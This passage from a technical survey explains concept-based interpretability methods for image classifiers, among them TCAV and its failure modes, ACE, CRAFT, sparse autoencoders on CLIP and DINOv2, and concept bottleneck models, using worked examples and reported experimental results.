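3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of vectors. Its decision boundary is a flat surface, or hyperplane, in the space of activations.
4. Take the vector v of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped images. This is the concept activation vector, or CAV.
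5. For each zebra photograph x, compute how fast the zebra logit h changes as the activations move along the CAV:

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

6. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. This is the TCAV score.

Suppose the layer has only two activations and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). For one zebra photograph, the gradient of the logit is (2, −1), so the derivative is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. For another, the gradient is (0.5, −1), which gives 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. One of the two derivatives is positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5.

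Counting only the signs of the derivatives ignores the size of the effect. If the first derivative were 40 instead of 0.4, the score would still be 0.5. A concept that barely raises the logit in every photograph scores 1, while a concept that raises it greatly in 60% of them and lowers it slightly in the rest scores only 0.6. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could include the sizes.

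The loss is greatest near the output. After the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, only averaging and a weighted sum remain, so the gradient is the same for every image. Each run at this layer therefore gives a score of exactly 0 or 1, however weak the effect, as *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) points out.

A linear classifier produces a CAV even when the "concept" images are chosen at random. To filter out meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dots" had a high score for the class "zebra", but the test removed this result.

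The test now takes less computation. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses 30 CAVs per concept. The melanoma study uses 20 and compares their scores with those of CAVs that separate one random set from another, so it does not rely on the assumption that a meaningless direction scores 0.5 on average.

A concept can pass the test even if its effect is very small. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of 0.52 over 500 runs is highly significant, although it is barely above 0.5, the score for no effect. The test also cannot reveal a fault in the concept images, because only the random images change between runs. If every striped object in the concept images stood on grass, all 500 CAVs could point partly towards grass.

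To compare closely related concepts, Kim and colleagues replace the random images with images of the alternatives. A CAV for "striped" against "dotted" and "meshed" shows which of these textures matters more to the network's classification of zebras, rather than whether texture matters at all. They call this relative TCAV and use it for many of their published results.

### Kim and colleagues' experiments

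TCAV's scores for GoogLeNet and Inception v3 largely matched common sense. Red mattered for classifying fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Arms mattered more for "dumbbell" than other concepts did, consistent with an earlier synthesised image of a dumbbell with an arm holding it. TCAV also linked the concept "female" to aprons and a racial group to ping-pong balls, although neither network had labels for gender or race.

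These results are plausible, but nobody knew independently what the networks relied on, so Kim and colleagues built a case in which they could find out. They wrote a caption at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words such as "rabbit". A network could learn the class from the picture, the caption or both, so they measured its accuracy on photographs without captions to see which it had used.

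For cabs, accuracy stayed high at every noise level, so all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, accuracy rose as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV score for the picture followed the same pattern in both classes. This is evidence that TCAV scores are faithful to what a network uses, though it comes from four networks and a choice between two easily separated concepts.

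Kim and colleagues then asked 50 online workers to make the same judgement from attribution maps. Each worker saw Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps for one network, which had been trained with either entirely correct or entirely random captions. For each class and method, the worker looked at four photographs with their maps and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on a ten-point scale.

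The workers identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two methods led them to the correct answer, the other did not.

The experiment shows that people could not use these maps to compare two concepts, but the maps may still have been faithful, since a correct map can be hard to read. The workers did not see any TCAV scores. Kim and colleagues compared those scores with the networks' accuracy themselves, so the two methods were not tested in the same way.

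They also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe). For grade 4, the signs that doctors look for scored highly and an irrelevant sign scored low. But for grade 1, a type of aneurysm that usually indicates grade 2 also scored highly.

This was consistent with a known error, in which the network graded mild cases as moderate. The network often made this error, and the doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1. TCAV suggested a cause for the errors, but nobody tested it by changing the network and checking whether it made fewer of them.

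### Directions that the network does not use

If a linear classifier can find stripes in a layer's activations, the layer encodes stripes, but the network may not use that information. TCAV is supposed to test encoding and use separately. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier's accuracy as a measure of whether the network encodes a concept, and the derivative as a measure of whether it uses the concept.

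The derivative shows whether the prediction depends on a concept only if the CAV points towards that concept and nothing else. Consider a skin-cancer classifier with two activations, one that tracks melanoma and one that tracks the dark rim of a microscope lens. The melanoma logit equals the first activation, so its gradient is always (1, 0). The true direction of the lens is (0, 1), and the derivative along it is zero. But if most of the example images with a lens also show a melanoma, the linear classifier may find the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead. The derivative is then 0.6 for every image, and the TCAV score for the lens is 1 even though the lens has no effect on the logit.

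Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) found this kind of error in an experiment reported in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a network on skin photographs that never showed a microscope lens, so it could not have learned to use one as a shortcut. They then added lenses to some of the melanoma test images, varying the share so that the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. CAV-based scores kept giving the lens substantial importance. The linear-probe score, which measures only how well a classifier can detect the concept, rose with the correlation.

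In a second test, they added a timestamp that no network had seen in training. With ordinary CAVs, its measured importance ranged from 0.5% to 11% of the total for all concepts and classes, depending on how often the timestamp appeared with a lens.

Researchers call two concepts entangled when the CAV for one also responds to the other. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a dataset of simple coloured shapes. In one version colours and shapes were independent, while in another only triangles could be red. Red should not matter for the class "striped triangles". In the first version only stripes and triangles had consistently high TCAV scores for that class, but in the second red did too.

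Nicolson and colleagues call the score for red misleading because the network recognised all 2,374 test images with a striped triangle. The network therefore probably doesn't need red. But everything red in its training images was a triangle, so red may still have raised the logit a little without causing a mistake. Even in an artificial dataset like this one, it is hard to say what the right score is.

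They also found that CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts tend to point away from each other. Each object in their dataset had only one colour, so the CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green". Its score therefore does not measure the effect of redness alone.

### The choice of images and layer

Different photographs of the same concept can give very different CAVs. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same scene classifier as before to compare CAVs for 32 concepts from ADE20k with CAVs for the same concepts from Pascal. Both sets detected their concepts reasonably well, but the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for a concept was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For "bag" it was 0.006. One likely reason is that the datasets show different things. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

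Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing concept images that resemble the network's training data, though they admit that this is difficult because few datasets have suitable labels. They also recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. If a network can recognise a bathroom more easily than a toilet, a shower or a bathtub, it probably does not identify the room by first finding these objects. This is a useful warning but not a proof, because a network might rely on a rough version of a concept that it cannot detect accurately.

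Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove under mild assumptions that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. In experiments on images, text and tables, the variance of CAVs fell as predicted, but in most settings the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling as N grew.

This again happens because the score counts only the signs of the derivatives. If the derivative for a photograph is almost zero, a tiny change in the CAV can flip the derivative's sign, and the photograph goes from counting fully to not counting at all. A more precise CAV makes the changes smaller but does not stop the flips. A user may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and conclude first that the concept matters and then that it does not.

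The choice of layer can reverse a conclusion. In a network that Nicolson and colleagues trained on coloured shapes, the concept "cross" influenced the class "solid red squares" positively in one layer and negatively in the next, although classifiers could detect crosses in both layers with over 93% accuracy. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, stripes appeared to matter for classifying tigers and leopards in the second-to-last layer they tested, but not in earlier ones.

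Such reversals were the exception. Nicolson and colleagues scored agreement between layers from 0, when the layers are evenly split, to 1, when all agree. The average was 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts, but 14% of the combinations scored 0.5 or less. Nicolson's team suggests that CAVs from different layers represent different aspects of a concept, so the test measures something slightly different at each layer.

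### Concept images altered to mislead

Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that someone could change the result on purpose without touching the network. For each concept image x, their attack looks for a small change δ that moves the image's activations towards a chosen point μ:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − μ‖, with no pixel value changing by more than 8/255

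The limit is about 3% of the range of pixel values. To make a concept look unimportant, they set μ to the average activations of unrelated images. To make it look important, they used the average for a concept that did matter. Trained on the altered images, the linear classifier then learned a CAV that pointed in the wrong direction.

After such an attack, scales appeared less important to several snake classes. Corgi images altered to produce activations like those of honeycomb textures made "corgi" look important to the class "honeycomb". Brown and Kvinge measured importance by the average size of the derivative instead of its sign, so replacing the count with an average does not prevent the attack. The effect varied in strength by class and layer, and for one snake class the score in one layer hardly changed.

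The attack worked without access to the network under study. Brown and Kvinge used one network to alter images of stripes, then tested two others, including a vision transformer. Before the attack, every tested layer of both networks was sensitive to stripes when classifying zebras, but afterwards none was.

An attacker needs to control the concept images, so the danger is smaller for a hospital that takes its own photographs than for an auditor who downloads a public collection. The attack also shows, more generally, that a person who sees only stripes in the concept images cannot conclude that the CAV represents stripes.

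### What the linear classifier learns

Researchers usually judge a CAV by the accuracy of the classifier that produced it. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, argue that this accuracy shows very little. They trained classifiers for 148 kinds of object on the activations of a ResNet. For "horse", for example, they used 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without. Then they collected photographs that the classifier had wrongly labelled "horse", and trained a second classifier to distinguish these from other photographs without horses.

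The second classifier was trained without any examples of its concept. On new photographs, such classifiers still detected the concept with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary classifiers. The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the similarity between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, was 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary classifiers rely heavily on things that merely accompany the concept. However, how they selected the images may explain part of the similarity. They used the first classifier to choose the photographs for the second, and some of its mistakes may have come from cows or dogs that look like horses rather than from pastures.

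A second, more direct test kept the object in each test photograph but replaced the background with one from a random image. The accuracy of the ordinary classifiers fell from about 83% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The pasted images look unnatural, which may explain some of the drop, but heat maps and synthesised images also showed a reliance on backgrounds. The CAV for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for "building" responded to the upper corners of the picture, where there is often sky.

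The CAVs still captured some information about their concepts. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog" across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, dog breeds scored about 0.7, while most other classes stayed near 0.5. A CAV may therefore be good enough to distinguish dog breeds from vehicles, but not to show whether a network uses the dog or the lawn behind it.

### Proposed repairs

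Schnoor and colleagues deal with the instability of the score by replacing each vote of 0 or 1 with a gradual one:

score = average of Φ(α S(x))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The parameter α sets how steeply it rises. With α = 10, derivatives of 0.01 and −0.01 count as 0.54 and 0.46 instead of 1 and 0. The derivatives in the earlier example, 0.4 and −0.5, still count as almost exactly 1 and 0.

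Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the scores. Schnoor and colleagues prefer to use all the images for a single CAV instead. Under a simplified statistical model, they prove that a suitable α gives the same average score as the repeated runs with no greater variance. Neither method corrects a CAV that consistently points in the wrong direction.

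Other repairs concern the direction itself. One takes the average activations of the concept images and subtracts the average for the other images:

v ∝ μ₊ − μ₋

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend this method for a stable CAV because it is fast and the resulting CAV varied least for a given amount of computation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites experiments by Frederik Pahde and colleagues in which a vector of this kind, the pattern CAV, also followed an unwanted concept better than classifier weights did when the data were noisy.

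Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried two further changes. A segmentation CAV learns from outlines of the object, so that it responds where the object is. A translation-invariant CAV gives a channel the same weight at every position, which made reliance on the upper corners less common but did not eliminate it. They compared the accuracy of the resulting CAVs on ordinary photographs and on those with random backgrounds:

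| Type of CAV | Ordinary photographs | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Linear classifier, translation-invariant | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Pattern | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| Segmentation, translation-invariant | 72.8% | 60.7% |

The pattern CAV did worst on random backgrounds because it relies on averaging. If 99 of 100 horse photographs show grass, the one without it hardly affects the mean. A direction that is stable and resists noise can therefore still represent the wrong thing. Segmentation CAVs did best, but they were right only about 60% of the time and need outlines of the concept, which do not exist for a property such as "blurred".

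Better example images can prevent some of the confusion. The *Reproducibility study* advises taking all the images for a CAV from one class when the concept is an unwanted artefact. If every image shows a harmless mole, half of them with a ruler, the classifier behind the CAV cannot use melanoma to find the ruler. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs for several layers and checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities. When they tested medical concepts on a melanoma classifier, CAVs trained with random images as negative examples were only 50% to 65% accurate. They therefore also used images in which experts had marked the concept as absent, and found that the choice of negative examples could substantially change what a CAV meant.

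Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the concepts and the class labels together, instead of testing concepts one at a time. Where two concepts overlap, ICON assigns the shared variance to the one that contributes more. For the network trained without microscope lenses, the lens's share was less than 1% in the last two layers, however strongly the lens correlated with melanoma. Across ten networks trained with lenses on 0% to 90% of melanomas, the lens's share of the importance at the logit rose from about 0 to 43%.

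ICON handles correlated concepts better than CAVs in these tests, but it still measures association, and a concept can account for variance in a layer without affecting the label. In the early layers, ICON found the lens even in the network that did not use it, and its results differed between the networks only in the later layers. ICON could also miss a weaker concept that the network uses, because it assigns shared variance to the stronger one.

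An ICON result, unlike a set of TCAV scores, includes the share of the variance that none of the chosen concepts explains. A large remainder can mean that the network encodes those concepts in a way that a linear method cannot detect, or that it relies on something nobody thought to include.

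## Concepts extracted from a network's own activations

TCAV users can test a network only for concepts they think of. To find out how it recognises basketball photographs, they might collect pictures of balls, hoops and wooden floors, but not of players' jerseys. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, found that jerseys mattered more than any other concept, including the ball, to Inception v3's classification of basketball photographs. Of the 50 training photographs they checked from that class, 48 contained a jersey.

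ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) searches a network's activations for recurring patterns, which people then have to recognise. It can find concepts that nobody thought to test, but Lee and colleagues point out that some of them may mean nothing to a person.

### Grouping image segments with ACE

ACE explains one class at a time:

1. Take 50 photographs of the class and divide each into small regions, called segments, at three levels of detail: 15, 50 and 80 segments. The larger segments tend to show objects or their parts, and the smaller ones textures.
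2. Enlarge each segment to the size of a full image, fill the space around it with grey and record its activations in a late layer.
3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each segment to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its segments and repeats.
4. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each centre, and discard clusters that are very small or come from only a few photographs.
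5. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the concept images.

Thirty people checked ACE's concepts. They picked the odd one out of six pictures correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts labelled by hand. They also judged four segments of one concept more meaningful than four random segments of the same class in 95.6% of cases. They agreed less when asked to describe a concept in one word, with only 56% on average giving the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

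These tests measure coherence and plausibility, and ACE's filtering probably improved its results on them. The fourth step keeps at most 1,000 of the about 7,250 segments produced from fifty photographs.

To test whether the concepts affected the network's predictions, Ghorbani and colleagues removed them from 1,000 photographs in order of importance. Without the top five, the network misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly. With only the top five, it reached about 80% of its original accuracy. They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, including "zebra", the network labelled more than 80% of these images correctly. For such classes, the network seems to need little information about how the parts fit together.

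ACE sometimes returns what looks like the same concept several times. It treated calm, wavy and shiny water as separate concepts, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network distinguishes them. ACE also assigns each segment to only one cluster, even if the segment shows both fur and grass.

### Activations as sums of dictionary entries

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that ACE and several later methods solve versions of the same problem. Let A be a table of activations with one row for each of n image crops and one column for each of p channels. The aim is to approximate it as

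A ≈ UVᵀ

V is the dictionary, and each of its k columns is a direction that stands for one concept. Each row of U contains the coefficients of one crop, which give the amount of each concept in it. All the methods minimise the squared difference between A and UVᵀ, but under different constraints:

- K-means, used in ACE: each row of U contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros.
- Principal component analysis (PCA): the columns of V are perpendicular to one another and have length 1.
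- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF): neither U nor V contains negative numbers.
- Sparse autoencoders: a small network computes U from A, and only a few coefficients per row may differ from zero.

Suppose a layer has three channels, and three crops show a dog's fur, grass, and fur against grass. Their activation vectors are (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 2). NMF with two concepts can use the first two vectors as its dictionary. The coefficients are then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the fit is exact because (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 2) = (2, 2, 2).

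K-means with two clusters must group the mixed crop with either fur or grass. If it groups the crop with fur, that cluster's centre is (2, 1.5, 1), which matches neither crop. The total squared error is 2.5, or 11% of the sum of the squared activations.

PCA also fits all three crops exactly, but its directions, before scaling to length 1, are (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1). The fur crop is their sum, the grass crop is the first minus the second, and the mixed crop is twice the first. A person would probably struggle to name either direction, since the first combines fur and grass and the second is fur minus grass.

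Fel and colleagues compared the three older methods on ten ImageNet classes. These are the results for the last layer of a ResNet-50:

| Method | Relative error | Coefficients equal to zero | Instability between subsets of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |

They prefer NMF as a compromise. It can describe a crop as several concepts, and because it only adds concepts together, they tend to be recognisable parts. PCA can also miss a concept that every image of a class shares, such as a dog's head, because it finds directions in which the images differ.

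### CRAFT

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) developed NMF into a full explanation method. They start with the images that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, because they want to explain the network rather than the dataset. They cut rectangular crops from these images and enlarge them. This avoids ACE's grey filling, which may affect the activations, and modern networks have usually seen crops during training. They then average each channel's activations over all positions in a crop, so that grass at the top of a picture counts as the same concept as grass at the bottom. Finally, they use NMF to factorise the resulting table of averages into 25 concepts.

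Some concepts from a late layer are hard to understand because the network gradually merges everything that belongs to a class. CRAFT can split such a concept by taking the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorising their activations in an earlier layer. In a test of this step, people looked for the odd one out among five crops of the same class. Machine-learning experts found it 70% of the time for the original concepts and 75% for the sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. Lay people found it 61% and 67% of the time. Both groups did much better than the 20% expected from guessing, but the task was evidently harder than ACE's.

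CRAFT measures importance by changing the concepts and running the rest of the network. It multiplies each coefficient of an image by a random number M_i between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the dictionary and records the output Y. The total Sobol index of concept i is the share of the output's variance that remains on average when all the other multipliers are fixed:

S_i = E[Var(Y | all M except M_i)] / Var(Y)

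If Y = 3M₁ + M₂, for example, the two concepts contribute variances in the ratio 9 to 1, so their indices are 0.9 and 0.1. Unlike a TCAV score, the index reflects the size of the effect and interactions between concepts. However, it does not show the direction of the effect, so the indices would be the same for Y = 3M₁ − M₂, in which the second concept counts against the class.

To test the ranking, Fel and colleagues removed concepts from the activations of 100,000 images in order of importance. The logit fell faster when they ranked the concepts by Sobol index than when they used TCAV scores.

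CRAFT also shows where each concept appears in a photograph. It finds a new image's coefficients by solving an optimisation problem, so it has no simple formula to differentiate. Instead, it uses implicit differentiation, which differentiates the conditions that hold at the solution. This gives the gradient of each coefficient with respect to the pixels, which Grad-CAM or another attribution method can turn into a map for that concept. These maps have the same weaknesses as the attribution method used.

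In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary attribution map did not explain the mistake. CRAFT found two influential concepts, dirt and the kind of ski trousers people wear to clear snow, and located the trousers concept on the astronaut's legs.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people predict a classifier's output on new images. For a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, people who had studied CRAFT's explanations were right 94% of the time, compared with 82% with Grad-CAM, 71% with ACE and 62% without explanations. For a classifier of leaves, CRAFT's advantage over the best attribution maps was tiny. For two species of fox, people did worse with CRAFT (52%) than without any explanation (60%).

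### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2

NMF requires non-negative activations, which vision transformers do not generally have. It and other older methods also have to solve an optimisation problem to find the coefficients of each new input, which becomes too slow for very large models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). A sparse autoencoder replaces this search with a single calculation. In the common TopK version, it rewrites an activation vector x as

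z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The first line computes a coefficient for every dictionary entry, keeps the K largest and sets the others to zero. The second adds up the chosen entries (columns of W_dec) to rebuild the vector. Training adjusts both sets of weights and the offset b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. The dictionary is usually larger than the layer itself, so that features that share units through superposition can have separate entries.

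Researchers described signals with a few entries from a large dictionary long before they applied the idea to neural networks. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field decomposed natural images this way and found entries that resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Researchers later applied sparse autoencoders to language models before the method became common in vision.

Much of the vision work is on CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels. This work uses a lot of data. For DINOv2, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) used 1.3 million photographs with about 261 activation vectors each, or about 17 billion vectors over 50 passes.

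*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives the most systematic account of the results, with manual descriptions of about 6,600 dictionary entries from every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. Entries in early layers responded to colours, lines and positions, and those in later layers to objects and their parts. One first-layer entry detected L-shaped corners, but only when a corner fitted within a single patch. An entry in a later layer responded to the foreheads of many different animals. Sixteen non-experts, who did not know which they were looking at, found the entries easier to interpret than single neurons in every layer. The entries were hardest to interpret in the middle layers, where some represented things like the gap between two objects.

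### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained the same autoencoder on the same activations four times, changing only the random starting values. They paired up the entries of two dictionaries as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs:

stability = max over pairings of (1/k) Σ cos(v_i, v′_i)

On DINOv2, a TopK autoencoder scored only 0.54. Fel and colleagues interpret this as roughly half the concepts staying the same and the other half being replaced, but the average would also be 0.54 if every entry had turned by 57 degrees. The second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close match in another.

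The earlier example shows how two dictionaries can fit equally well. Suppose the only crops are (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4). The dictionary of fur, (2, 1, 0), and grass, (0, 1, 2), fits them exactly with coefficients (2, 1) and (1, 2). A dictionary made of the two crops themselves, whose entries mean "mostly fur" and "mostly grass", also fits exactly, with coefficients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Training a sparse autoencoder would favour the second dictionary because it needs only one active entry per crop. NMF has the same ambiguity, since none of these numbers is negative. The CRAFT paper concedes that its solutions may not be unique, although they varied little between runs.

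Archetypal autoencoders restrict the choice by requiring every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over hundreds of millions of vectors would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first reduce them to 32,000 cluster centres C:

V = (WC + Λ)ᵀ

The weights in each row of W are non-negative and add up to 1. Λ is a small correction that lets the entries move slightly away from these averages, and the version that includes it is called relaxed. It fits DINOv2's activations almost as well as a TopK autoencoder and is about as stable as semi-NMF, a variant of NMF that accepts negative activations:

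| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

This method found 16,000 concepts in DINOv2, including one for dogs' shadows and another that responded to barbers but not to their customers.

A stable dictionary can still be wrong. In the example with two mixed crops, every weighted average contains both fur and grass, so a strictly archetypal autoencoder would reliably miss pure fur. The published pseudocode also starts training from the cluster centres, so runs that share these centres begin with the same dictionary, which may explain part of their agreement.

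Fel and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find known concepts. They made collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, such as different gems, and checked how well the best single dictionary entry indicated whether each object was present. On DINOv2, archetypal autoencoders were right 95% of the time and TopK autoencoders 81%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set, so the TopK autoencoders had learned little about the individual objects.

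### Comparisons with random networks and dictionaries

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT by running it on a ResNet-50 with random weights. They concluded that it passed because the concepts for "chain saw" were very different from the trained network's and mainly grouped crops by colour. This is thin evidence, since they showed three concepts for one class and compared them by eye. The result also suggests that coherent groups do not prove that a network has learned anything, since people could probably pick a green crop out of four brown ones even if the groups came from random weights.

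The most detailed comparison of restricted and fully trained sparse autoencoders uses language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the dictionary or the encoder at random values, or let the dictionary change only slightly from random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of editing the model's behaviour, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

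Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43% but missed most of the rarer ones. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions, whatever kind of model the activations come from.

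Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made a similar comparison for CLIP and DINOv2. Of the measures they tested, only their own reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. They first match each human label, such as "striped belly", with a group of entries that together respond to the labelled images, because an autoencoder may split the concept into one entry for stripes and another for bellies. Then they use pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain belly and with a striped one. The matching entries should switch on when the stripes appear and off when they disappear.

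Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but often responded less correctly to the edited images, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. A large dictionary has more entries, and so more chances of a coincidental match. The test is limited to concepts that people have labelled, so it would miss an entry that the network relies on but nobody has a word for.

### Whether the network uses the directions

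A concept can help reconstruct the activations without affecting the label. Fel and colleagues (2023) give the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards. In the earlier example, suppose that the logit for "dog" equals the first channel. Fur adds 2 to the logit and grass adds 0, although an exact reconstruction needs both.

The choice of dictionary also affects how important each concept appears. With the PCA directions, the fur crop is (1, 1, 1) + (1, 0, −1), and each term adds 1 to the logit, so two concepts now appear equally important even though the crop and the logit are the same. Measuring importance accurately does not remove this ambiguity, because both calculations are correct for their own dictionary.

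Defenders of these methods respond by altering the network and measuring the effect. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of a ResNet-18 with ten classes and found an entry associated with churches. Reducing the classifier's weights on the channels that make up this entry cut the accuracy for churches to almost zero and left the other classes nearly unchanged. This shows that the entry captures something the network needs to recognise churches. But an entry that corresponds to a whole class reveals little about how the network recognises that class. A second entry, for tower-like shapes, was more informative. Suppressing it made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, which have other recognisable features such as stained glass.

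*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also tests the inner layers. The researchers selected the entries in each layer that most influenced a prediction and measured how much of the logit these entries preserved on their own. Averaged over different numbers of entries, the score was 94% for the ordinary vision transformer, 85% for DINOv2 and 82% for CLIP. The best selections of single neurons scored 61%, 43% and 32%, and random entries scored about 30% or less. This is good evidence that the entries carry information that later layers use, but it does not show that they are the only suitable directions, because the study did not compare them with other dictionaries that fit equally well.

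*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the entries as hypotheses, a sensible response to both problems. If removing a direction changes the label as predicted, the result holds even if another autoencoder would have divided the activations differently. A claim that the network has exactly these concepts is much harder to defend.

### Who names the concepts

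These methods return directions and example images, which people must then interpret. The CRAFT researchers admit that some of their concepts are hard to label and that viewers may see what they expect. The researchers who described the 6,600 entries tried to reduce such errors by checking one another's descriptions. They were wary of automatic naming with CLIP because it relies on a fixed vocabulary and has difficulty with subtle concepts.

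*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by starting with the names. It uses vision-language models to list attributes of each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model to find them in the photographs, so nobody has to collect example images. It then computes a concept activation vector for each attribute that appears often enough. But the network is again tested only for concepts on a list, even though a model now writes it, so ConEx would also miss jerseys if they were left off the list for "basketball".

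## Classifiers that must predict through named concepts

A concept found in a network's activations may play no part in its predictions. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided this problem by building classifiers that first predict the concepts and then predict the class from the concepts alone. Given a photograph of a bird, the model scores a list of attributes, such as "yellow belly" and "black wing", and computes the species from these scores. Users can read the scores, correct one by hand, and see whether the predicted species changes.

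Researchers had built classifiers of this kind for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues showed that almost any modern network can be turned into a concept bottleneck model. The developer resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a loss term that trains each unit to predict its concept.

### Three ways to train the model

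The first part of the model, g, turns an image x into concept scores, and the second part, f, turns the scores into a class, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Training requires images with labels for both the concepts c and the class y. If L_C measures the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the class, there are three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent: g minimises L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises L_Y(f(c), y), using the true concept labels. The two parts work together only after training.
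- Sequential: g learns in the same way, but f then learns from g's scores by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint: both parts learn at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c).

The number λ sets how much weight the joint model's training gives to predicting the concepts correctly. If λ is zero, the joint model is an ordinary network with a narrow layer whose units need not correspond to any concept.

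### Birds and knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues tested the models on two datasets. The first, CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and they used 112 of its yes-or-no attributes as concepts. The attribute labels were noisy, so they replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If most crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it. The second dataset contains 36,369 knee X-rays, and the task is to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. The concepts are ten features that radiologists had assessed for each X-ray, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space.

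| Model | Birds: wrong species | Knees: root mean square error of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

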